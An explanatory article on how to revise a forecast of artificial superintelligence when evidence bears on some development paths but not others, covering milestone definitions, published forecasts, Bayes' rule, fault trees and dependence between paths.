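# How to update a probability of artificial superintelligence when evidence bears on some paths and not others

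## What is being forecast and how a probability is updated

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans, or large organizations of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists yet. Researchers and professional forecasters publish probabilities that one will exist by a given year, and they revise them as new models, experiments and policies appear. Revising the probabilities is difficult because ASI could come about in more than one way, and most evidence bears on only some of them.

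Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of ASI by 2035 at 57%. She then learns that progress in large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, has stalled. The leading companies have trained much bigger models, but these are hardly better than the old ones. She should presumably lower her estimate, but how far depends on how she expected ASI to be built. If she expected it to come only from language models, most of her reason for the estimate is gone. If much of her estimate rested on a kind of method that nobody has invented yet, she should lower it far less.

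A *path* is a distinct way of reaching ASI, such as scaling up present methods or finding a new kind of method. Her 57% is a *total*, meaning the chance that at least one path leads to ASI by the stated date.

### AGI, ASI and the milestones around them

Most published forecasts concern something short of ASI. The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of AGI require very different levels of capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for a system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reserves it for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months. A person could believe without contradiction that AGI is almost here by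 DeepMind's definition and ten years off by METR's.

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for ASI well above either. A system has to beat large collectives of human experts at virtually everything, which excludes programs such as AlphaGo that are superhuman at one game. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. ASI would reliably outperform that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They deliberately leave the exact threshold imprecise because they treat intelligence as a continuum. A system that only matches human experts across a broad range of tasks exceeds their threshold for AGI but falls short of ASI.

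Several milestones that forecasters use lie in or near that middle zone. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses two of them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely wholly on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

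AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, defines HLMI as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question on the first "general AI system", and Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* copies its criteria. A single unified piece of software must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send it text, images and audio and do their best to identify it as a machine. According to a secondhand summary on Longterm Wiki, it must also show robotic capabilities and score highly on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

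Evidence can change the forecast for one of these targets without changing the forecast for another. If AI agents began to carry out research projects from first idea to finished result without help, the date for SAR should move closer, but Metaculus's date might hardly change because its robotics requirement would still be unmet. Better robot hands should bring Metaculus's date closer but might hardly affect the date for SAR. A steep rise in the cost of running models would delay HLMI, which has to be cheaper than human labour, but the definition of TED-AI has no such cost requirement.

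The milestones are still linked. The newsletter thezvi gives the usual argument that whoever has a SAR can use it to build better AI and so quickly reach TED-AI or ASI. A forecaster who accepts this should pass most of any change in her SAR estimate on to her ASI estimate. One who thinks a shortage of chips, or the time experiments take, would hold the automated researchers back should pass on less.

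### Where the forecasts stand

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most carefully specified of the recent figures. It reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes the target more loosely, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is unclear which standard the panelists had in mind. The event they forecast is that more than half of the panel will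 agree that AGI exists, which is not the same as AGI existing.

| Target | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely during 2027, given no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| "Weakly general" AI, a less demanding target | Metaculus, some time after June 2026 | Median September 2027 |
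| "General" AI | Metaculus, some time after June 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| HLMI | AI Impacts survey, December 2024, reported by Portfolio | 50% by 2042 |
| AGI, by the panel's definition | Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Median 2047, given that it comes before 2100 |
| AGI, by the panel's definition | Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Median 2050, given that it comes before 2100 |
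| Automation of every occupation becomes possible | AI Impacts survey, December 2024, reported by Portfolio | 50% by 2098 |

The forecast dates range from 2027 to 2098, and much of that spread comes from wording. In one survey, AI Impacts got 2042 when it asked about tasks and 2098 when it asked about occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The researchers do not know why the two answers are 56 years apart. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* offered two possible explanations for the same pattern in an earlier round. Respondents may expect people to keep a few jobs that machines could do, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought carefully about the questions. Either way, the survey is better evidence of how much a definition matters than of any particular year.

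The age of a forecast matters too. The AI Impacts respondents answered in December 2024, and only 10% of those invited replied. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more recent, but its near-term expectations look low. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is only weak evidence that the panel's later dates are also too late, because software tasks are a small part of what its definition of AGI requires.

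Metaculus's median forecast date for weakly general AI was September 2027 in its October 2025 list and June 2028 in its June 2026 list, and it later returned to September 2027. Readers cannot tell from the median alone which news caused each change.

Some of the entries in the table are *conditional* forecasts: they give the probability of an event on the assumption that something else holds. An *unconditional* forecast makes no such assumption. The difference is easy to miss. "Median 2050" looks like a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the experts' 2050 assumes that the panel will recognise AGI at some point before 2100, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts' conditional figures of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 become 20% and 60% in the same way, so the year in which the unconditional chance passes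 50% lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (These products are approximate, because the institute reports a separate median for each answer.)

### Odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A probability can also be written as *odds*, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The invented forecaster's 57% is odds of 57 to 43, or about 1.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so odds of 3 to 1 give 3 / (1 + 3) = 75%.

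Odds are convenient because they make updating a single multiplication. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, then reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 50% probability, then sees a test result that had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 20 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 by 3 gives odds of 3, which is a probability of 75%.

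A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, even if the news is striking. The size of the change in percentage points depends on the starting probability. A ratio of 3 raises a probability of 50% to 75%, 90% to about 96%, and 5% to about 14%. Two forecasters who agree on the strength of a piece of evidence may therefore report very different changes, so percentage points are a poor measure of that strength.

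Bayes' rule can also be used to infer, from a change in someone's probability, how strong they took the evidence to be. According to Inc. Russia, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026. His odds rose from 1 to 65/35, or about 1.86. If he reasoned by Bayes' rule, he judged everything he had learned since his previous estimate to be about 1.86 times as probable if AGI comes by 2028 as if it does not.

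The revision came during a run of results in mathematics and physics that researchers had obtained with AI, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Anyone who wants to weigh such a result has to estimate how probable it would be if AGI were not close. A system might be extraordinary at mathematics, where software can check each step, and still be poor at much ordinary work. The more plausible that combination seems, the closer the likelihood ratio is to 1.

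### Why the total is not enough

A forecaster can apply Bayes' rule directly to the total probability of ASI if she has the right likelihood ratio. To update on the stall in language models, she needs the probability of a stall given that ASI arrives by 2035. She cannot estimate that without some view of how ASI would arrive, because a stall is much less likely if language models are about to become superintelligent than if ASI will come from something else.

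An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Two forecasters both give ASI by 2035 a 57% chance. For simplicity, assume that ASI would come either from language models or from some other source, but not both. Both forecasters give a stall a 10% chance if ASI will come from language models, and a 50% chance in every other case, including no ASI at all. They differ only in how likely they think language models are to be the source if ASI arrives by 2035. One says 90% and the other says 20%.

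For the forecaster who relies on language models, the probability of a stall given ASI is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. Given no ASI it is 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 14 / 50 = 0.28. Her odds fall from 1.33 to 0.37, and her probability of ASI falls from 57% to 27%. For her colleague, the probability of a stall given ASI is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. The ratio is 0.84, and his probability of ASI falls from 57% to 53%. They end 26 points apart, even though they started from the same total and agreed on what the same news would mean for each source.

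The 57% figure does not distinguish these two people. A practised forecaster may do the weighting correctly in her head, but neither she nor anyone else could check it afterwards from the total alone.

### The form of a usable question

This arithmetic only helps if the claim stays the same between updates. A usable question specifies the event, the date, and whether the forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown.

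The event should be a recognisable capability at a stated level. The term "timelines" is too vague, since by thezvi's count people measure half a dozen different things under that name, from the first system with some particular ability to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The date should be a specific day, since "by 2035" could mean the start of that year or the end of it.

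A forecast needs to specify whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown, because governments or companies might choose to hold AI development back, and that choice could matter more than any technical result. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown when they forecast SAR for 2027, though they call for one in the same post. To turn such a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster also needs the probability of a slowdown and the probability of ASI if one happens. Suppose she gives ASI a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening. Her unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

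A forecast of ASI "if there is no slowdown" can be either conditional or causal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post of November 2026, makes this distinction. A conditional forecast describes the futures in which a condition happens to hold, while a causal forecast describes what would follow from bringing the condition about. Governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing fast, so the futures without a slowdown probably include a disproportionate number in which progress was disappointing anyway. The probability of ASI across those futures may therefore be lower than the probability that ASI would arrive if governments resolved to leave the companies alone.

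The invented forecaster asks whether, by 31 December 2035, there will be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, or large organizations of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Her question is unconditional, so her probability must account for possible slowdowns. If the major powers agree on a pause in 2028, the question stays the same, but her 57% probability has to fall.

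## Dividing the estimate into paths

To work out how much the stall in language models should change her 57% estimate, the forecaster first has to list the ways ASI could arrive. Researchers have published several such lists but disagree about what belongs on them.

### What counts as a path

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known list of routes in *Superintelligence* (2014). His five are AI, biological enhancement of human brains, interfaces between brains and computers, networks of people that become superintelligent as a group, and whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer. Genewein and colleagues list four: scaling up present methods, a shift to a new paradigm, collectives of many AI agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

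| Path | Whose list | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Bostrom | The route is unclear and progress may come in jumps |
| Whole brain emulation | Bostrom | How finely a model has to copy the brain |
| Biological enhancement | Bostrom | Whether it can yield more than a weak form of superintelligence |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Bostrom | Whether a faster connection helps if the brain itself is the bottleneck |
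| Networks and organizations | Bostrom | How much cleverer better organization can make a group |
| Scaling | Genewein and colleagues | How more computation and data translate into ability |
| Paradigm shift | Genewein and colleagues | When a new method will appear, and what problems it will bring |
| Collectives of AI agents | Genewein and colleagues | What abilities emerge when many agents interact |
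| Recursive improvement | Genewein and colleagues | Whether the gains compound or peter out, with no precedent to go by |

Bostrom counts any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest as superintelligent, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a study guide to his book. An enhanced person or a well-run organization could therefore qualify. The forecaster's question is about an AI system, so it excludes the three of his routes that rely on human beings. Bostrom also expected little from some of these routes. *SRG 4*, the next instalment, lists his objections to brain-computer interfaces: implants carry health risks, and it is hard to get information into the brain better than the senses already do. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* reports his view that biological enhancement on its own may yield only a weak form of superintelligence.

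These routes could still affect the date. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom argued that enhanced humans would make faster progress in computer science and so bring about superintelligent machines sooner. This hardly matters for a forecast that ends in 2035, because a child born from an embryo selected in 2027 would be about eight by then.

Whole brain emulation is harder to dismiss, since an emulation runs on a computer. It needs less new theory than the other routes but very advanced technology, and the study guide gives Bostrom's very rough date for it as the middle of the century. Microscopes can already resolve enough detail but work too slowly, and specialists disagree about how much detail is enough. The physicist Richard Jones argues that a model would have to include individual molecules, which would make emulation infeasible.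 When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46% of the respondents from AGI conferences chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI researchers did. A forecaster with a 2035 deadline can reasonably include emulation in the entry for unlisted paths.

All four pathways on the DeepMind list start from AGI, so a probability taken from the list is conditional on AGI having arrived. The forecaster can make AGI a first step shared by every path and multiply by its probability, or she can redefine the paths so that they begin today. The second option suits her better here, because a stall in language models is evidence about how AGI would arrive as well as about what would come after it.

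A forecaster also has to decide where one path ends and the next begins. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the present recipe, with its fixed models trained mostly on human data, will not reach AGI without changes. They class ongoing work on better memory and on models that keep learning after release as evolutions of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a new architecture or training procedure. If a company released a language model that learned continually, a forecaster who had not settled this boundary could count the news as evidence for scaling, for a new method, or for both.

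Two paths can reasonably be estimated separately if some plausible piece of evidence would change one's probability and leave the other's nearly unchanged. Scaling and a new paradigm easily meet this test, as the stall in language models shows. Collectives are harder to separate from scaling. Genewein and colleagues suggest that millions of fast copies of a human-level system might together amount to ASI, but running those copies would take extra computation. The collective path therefore needs its own estimate only if organization adds something that the extra computation does not. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether groups of near-identical agents can gain much from working together.

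Agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it looks. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) says that the literature converges on the same four pathways, and cites Bostrom's book among its sources. But Bostrom has no separate entries for scaling or paradigm shifts, his networks consist mainly of people, and he discusses recursive improvement as part of the AI route. *Grounded Scaling* also cites the DeepMind report, so its list is hardly independent of that report.

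### Rival hypotheses and parallel routes

A list of rival hypotheses, only one of which can be true, requires different arithmetic from a list of routes that could all succeed, even though the two lists look much alike.

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) weighs six rival hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, meaning one with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Each hypothesis is tied to a quantity from biology. Cotra gave a probability of 5% to the computation a human brain performs while growing up, 10% to the computation performed over the whole of evolution, and 10% to an estimate based on the size of the human genome. She gave 20%, 30% and 15% to three estimates based on neural networks of roughly brain-like size, which differed in how long a model has to act before it gets feedback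 on its performance. The remaining 10% covered the chance that all six estimates were too low.

For each hypothesis, Cotra projected when somebody could afford the computation, then averaged the projections using the weights. Her median was around 2050. The inputs are now badly out of date, but the structure is sound. The hypotheses are mutually exclusive because each concerns the smallest amount of computation that would be enough. If the amount a brain performs during childhood were enough, a project that used as much as evolution did might also succeed, but it would use more than it needed.

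With rival hypotheses, the weights add up to 100% and the total is a weighted average:

total = weight 1 × chance of ASI if hypothesis 1 is true + weight 2 × chance of ASI if hypothesis 2 is true + ...

With parallel routes there are no weights. Each has a *path probability*, the chance that it would deliver ASI by the stated date whether or not another path gets there first. These can add up to more than 100%, because several paths may succeed in the same future. If the paths are independent, which they seldom are, the chance that at least one succeeds is

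total = 1 − (1 − path probability 1) × (1 − path probability 2) × ...

Suppose two entries with invented values of 80% and 20% belong to rival hypotheses with equal weights. Under one, ASI needs little computation and has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035; under the other, it needs a lot and has a 20% chance. The total is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%, and it rises to 80% if the forecaster learns that the second hypothesis is false. If the same values instead belong to two independent routes, the total is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84%, and it falls to 80% if she learns that the second route cannot lead to ASI. A forecaster who confuses the two structures can therefore move her estimate in the wrong direction.

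She could also divide her total according to which path will get there *first*, as in the previous section's example of the two forecasters. These shares are convenient because they exclude one another and add up to the total, but they lose information. If language models fail, a route that would have come second may now come first. Unlike a path probability, a 10% share for "everything else" does not show how likely that route was to succeed by the deadline.

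### Is recursive improvement a path?

Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement alongside the other three pathways, and there is a fair case for doing so. It has its own evidence, such as how much AI research AI systems can already do, and it can fail in its own way. It might also succeed even if it starts before anyone has built AGI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) includes a "self-improvement specialist", an idea taken from Bostrom. Such a system would be worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research, so it could start improving itself. A forecaster who considered only human researchers scaling up models or inventing methods would leave this possibility out of the estimate.

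The opposing view is that recursive improvement only speeds up the other paths, because an AI that improves AI has to improve something in particular. Genewein and colleagues describe three mechanisms: AI can write better code and designs for its successors, it can produce data and tools that later systems learn from or use, and groups of agents can specialize and use the resources they save to grow further. Each mechanism contributes to another path, since a new architecture is a paradigm shift whether a person or a machine thinks of it, better training data helps scaling, and specialization is how a collective would work.

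Barrett and Baum's model is a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Several branches lead to a first self-improving "seed AI", which then becomes ASI through recursive improvement. Every route in the model needs this last step, and all of them would fail if it were impossible. But the model covers only ASI that arises through recursive improvement, so it is not evidence that the step is unavoidable.

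A forecaster who wants to update path by path does better to treat recursive improvement as an accelerator of other paths. She probably already expects AI research assistants to help with scaling, and has raised that path's probability accordingly. If she then lists recursive improvement as a separate path, she counts many of the same futures twice. She can avoid this by estimating each path with and without the acceleration. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she gives AI a 40% chance of taking over most AI research by 2031. She gives scaling a 50% chance of delivering ASI by 2035 if that happens, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The path probability is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. When news about automated research changes the 40%, she can recalculate every path that such research would speed up. She can include the self-improvement specialist under new methods, provided she writes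 that down.

### Breaking a path into steps

A path may consist of steps that all have to happen. Whole brain emulation, for example, requires scanning a brain, translating the scans into a model and running the model. The probability of such a chain is a product, as long as each factor is conditional on the steps before it:

chance of A, B and C = chance of A × chance of B given A × chance of C given A and B

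*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, applied this method. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and they required it to be deployed at scale by 2043.

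| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Somebody invents cheap, capable robots and builds them at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
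| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and including the five possible derailments lowers the product to 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043, on a similar definition, at between roughly 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that their result had surprised them.

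Critics call this kind of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy* and make two complaints. The first is that it omits alternatives. The product gives the probability that all ten things happen, which equals the probability of the outcome only if there is no other way to reach it. An AI that was clumsy with physical work might still automate research, and that research might then solve the robotics problem. Success at one step can also make up for failure at another. Very efficient software, for example, would need far fewer chip factories. Ding and Wang's paper has a simple example. An AI agent with a 90% chance of success at each of six steps in a purchase completes all six 53% of the time if it never gets a second try. In practice, they note, a blocked agent tries another supplier. Researchers also try something else when an approach fails.

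The other complaint is that people set the conditional probabilities too low. To assign a probability to the growth of chip production, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to imagine a world in which the first four steps had already succeeded, which by their own figures had a 2.3% chance of happening. Someone who held those estimates and then saw all four steps succeed would have reason to think she had been too pessimistic about AI in general, and should raise her estimates for the remaining steps. It is hard to make that adjustment for a world one is only imagining, and small underestimates compound. Lowering each of ten steps from 90% to 80% reduces their product from 35% to 11%.

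Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but answer that their steps are generic enough to cover many kinds of algorithm, and that their one firm assumption about technology is that transformative AGI will run on semiconductor chips. They also say that they did condition on success. They expect factories and power plants to be built much faster in a world close to transformative AGI than they are today. They also expect more regulation, and a higher risk of war because a country that saw a rival pull ahead might lash out. Conditioning can therefore lower a step's probability as well as raise it.

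Defenders of the general method add that omitted routes matter little when the outcome could hardly happen without the listed steps. They also point out that critics have produced little evidence from past forecasts that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives estimates that are too low.

This dispute depends a good deal on the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to become at most about 100 times more cost-efficient within 15 years. They also thought it 80% likely that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, or about 440 times as much over 15 years, which is not wildly different. But they also estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a fixed task about threefold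 each year, which would be a factor of 14 million over 15 years. That trend may not last, and it describes tasks that models can already do, but a forecaster who expects even half of it in powers of ten, a factor of about 3,800, has good reason to go well above 16%.

The 0.4% is in any case the probability of a different event from ASI. An ASI that was very expensive to run and had no robot body would fail Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's test but pass the forecaster's. If she removed the steps for running costs and robots and kept the other figures, the product would rise to about 4%. She would also have to make the algorithms step stricter, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not require a system that far exceeds the best humans.

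Steps remain useful inside a path because they show where a piece of evidence belongs. A forecaster can guard against the fallacy by using few steps and by also multiplying out the conditions for the opposite outcome. For ASI *not* to arrive by 2035, scaling has to fall short, new methods have to come too late, and so on. Five such conditions at 70% each give a 17% chance of no ASI. A forecaster who gets 17% for no ASI and 4% for ASI has left out routes or set her conditional probabilities too low, since the two should add up to 100%.

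### The unlisted path

No list of paths is complete, so a forecaster needs an entry for the paths she has not listed. Barrett and Baum put the catch-all entries "other seed AI", "other novel design" and "other AGI" at several levels of their tree. They did not assign probabilities to these entries, and psychologists have found that people estimate the probability of catch-all categories badly.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a fuel problem, with a final branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch accounted for. One group saw the full tree, and another saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The first group attributed about 47 of every 100 failures to those three branches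 and "all other problems" combined, so the second group should have attributed roughly that number to "all other problems". Instead, it attributed 14 and assigned most of the difference to the causes still listed.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that the tree is complete because it was presented to them. The experiment mainly supported the first explanation and, to a lesser extent, the second. Including a line for "other" is therefore not enough. Before giving it a probability, a forecaster should look for routes that are not on her list, and preferably ask people who favour different ones.

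A long list causes the opposite error. In the car experiments, people judged a cause more important when they saw it as two separate branches, although extra detail within the branches made little difference, according to the abstract of *Fault Trees*. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such effects, called *support theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, and the judged probability of A as against B is

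support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Splitting a description into its parts, called *unpacking*, tends to increase its support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. In one study, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Their average answer was 58%. Others judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the parts added up to 53%. The parts for natural and unnatural causes therefore added up to 126%.

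The same thing could easily happen with ASI. Someone who lists "a new kind of method" as a single path might give it 25%. If she lists ten possible methods instead, 10% for each will look modest, yet ten independent paths at 10% give a combined chance of 65%. She should estimate the broad path first, then its parts, and look for the reason if the two disagree. Listing the parts may have reminded her of a real possibility, so the lower figure is not automatically right.

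She cannot get a number for the unlisted path from the experiments, because the car owners were dividing up failures that had already happened, whereas ASI may not arrive by any route. Bostrom's 2014 article is a more direct guide. It describes brain-inspired AI, AI derived from mathematical first principles, brute-force search, brain emulation and human enhancement. Training a neural network to predict text from the internet, now the most prominent approach, is not named. It would have fallen somewhere between brain-inspired AI and brute-force search, or under "other". This is only one case, and Bostrom was not trying to name every method, but it suggests that a list made today could miss something that matters within twelve years. A deadline at the end of 2035 leaves only nine years for somebody to find the unlisted method, raise the money and build the system. A few per cent may be reasonable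 for that date, and considerably more for 2060.

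## Giving each path a probability and combining them

The forecaster next needs a probability for each path on her list. She might mean the chance that the path could ever lead to ASI, that it would do so by the deadline, or that it would do so before any other path. People often confuse these three probabilities.

### Ever, by the date, or first

The probability that a path works by a given date can be much lower than the probability that it ever works. Someone might be nearly certain that a sufficiently detailed copy of a human brain would think, and still give whole brain emulation less than a 1% chance by 2035 because scanning is so slow. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, separated these two probabilities for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. His central estimate started with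 a 90% chance that AGI is possible at all, but gave only an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

An argument that scaling has no known ceiling therefore bears mostly on the probability that scaling ever produces superintelligence. To estimate the probability that it does so by 2035, the forecaster also needs to estimate how fast companies can add chips, power and data.

A path's probability is the chance that it would produce ASI by the deadline, even if another path gets there first. Suppose scaling produces ASI in 2031, and a new method would have produced it in 2034, still before the deadline. This future counts towards the probabilities of both paths.

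To judge what the new method "would have" done, the forecaster should picture its progress without help or hindrance from an ASI that came first. Once an ASI exists, it might quickly invent the new method, or its owners might shut down rival projects, and neither event shows how the method would have fared otherwise. Statisticians who study several causes of death at once have a similar difficulty. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models*, a commentary in that field, warns that imagining a world without the competing causes is often impossible or uninformative. The exercise makes more sense for ASI, because a path can drop out if, for instance, companies give up on a method or a government bans it.

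### Three paths and their total

The forecaster sorts the routes into three paths and estimates the chance that each would lead to ASI by 31 December 2035. Her figures are invented for illustration.

| Path | What it covers | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Present methods scaled up, including gradual improvements to them | 40% |
| B | A new kind of method | 20% |
| C | Any other route, including ones she has not thought of | 10% |

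Because her question is unconditional, each figure already allows for pauses, wars and other interruptions.

If the paths are independent, so that the success or failure of one gives no information about the others, the formula for parallel routes gives

total = 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1 − 0.432 = 56.8%

This is the 57% she started with, before rounding.

She can also work out limits that hold however the paths depend on each other. For example, path A might lead to ASI in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, B in 20 and C in 10. If B and C lead to ASI only in futures where A does too, 40 futures contain ASI. If no two paths lead to ASI in the same future, 70 do. The total probability must therefore lie between 40% and 70%. For any list of paths, the lower limit is the largest path probability, and the upper limit is the sum of all the path probabilities or 100%, whichever is smaller.

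The same picture gives limits for the *chance without A*, written r, which is the probability of ASI by the date given that A does not deliver it. A fails in 60 of the 100 futures. At the lower limit none of those 60 contains ASI, so r is 0%. At the upper limit 30 of them do, so r is 50%. Whatever the dependence, the total follows from r:

total = 0.4 + 0.6 × r

This equation gives a second way to calculate the total. The forecaster can estimate r directly by imagining that she learns on 1 January 2036 that scaling has not delivered ASI, and asking how likely it is that something else has. If her answer is far from the r that her path probabilities imply, she should find out why before going further, because r determines how far her total falls when evidence lowers her probability of A.

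### How the paths depend on each other

Under independence, A's success or failure doesn't change the chances of B and C, so r = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. This assumption is most plausible for paths that face different obstacles. For example, whole brain emulation depends on how fast microscopes can scan a brain, and better language models might do little to speed up scanning. Similarly, a shortage of training text would hurt scaling but might hardly matter to a new method that learned from much less data. According to Genewein and colleagues, the cost of continued growth could become a major bottleneck if progress depends solely on scaling, but only a minor one if progress comes mainly from better algorithms.

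These are reasons to expect weak dependence between some paths. They do not show that those paths are independent, since every path needs skilled researchers, electricity and at least some chips.

A **common cause** is a factor, such as money, chips or regulation, that raises or lowers the probability of several paths together. Suppose the forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be "easy" or "hard" for AI. In an easy world, investors keep funding AI, governments mostly stay out of the way, and the research problems can be solved. In a hard world, none of this is true. She treats the paths as independent within each kind of world.

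| | A | B | C | At least one path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy world | 60% | 30% | 15% | 76.2% |
| Hard world | 20% | 10% | 5% | 31.6% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 10% | 53.9% |

The path probabilities are the same as before, but the total has dropped from 56.8% to 53.9%. This is because the paths now tend to succeed together in the easy worlds, and a second success adds nothing to the total.

The chance without A drops further, because A's failure is now evidence about the kind of world she is in. A fails in 40% of easy worlds and 80% of hard ones, so if it fails, the odds are 2 to 1 that the world is hard. The chance that B or C delivers is 40.5% in an easy world and 14.5% in a hard one. This gives

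r = 1/3 × 40.5% + 2/3 × 14.5% = 23.2%

Several of the obstacles that Genewein and colleagues list could slow more than one path at once. One is that research gets harder as a field matures. They cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computation, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If this slowed hardware progress, it would slow scaling directly and leave people working on new methods with less computation for their experiments. They add, however, that AI systems doing research could more than make up for the extra effort. They also expect progress on one path to boost the others. Better language models, for instance, could help researchers invent the method that replaces them.

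Regulation is a common cause only if it covers both paths. A licensing rule for training runs above a certain amount of computation would mainly restrict A, and might push developers towards B. A general moratorium on advanced AI would hold back both.

There may also be very few fundamentally different ways to build a general intelligence. If so, A and B would probably have to solve some of the same problems, so the failure of one would count heavily against the other.

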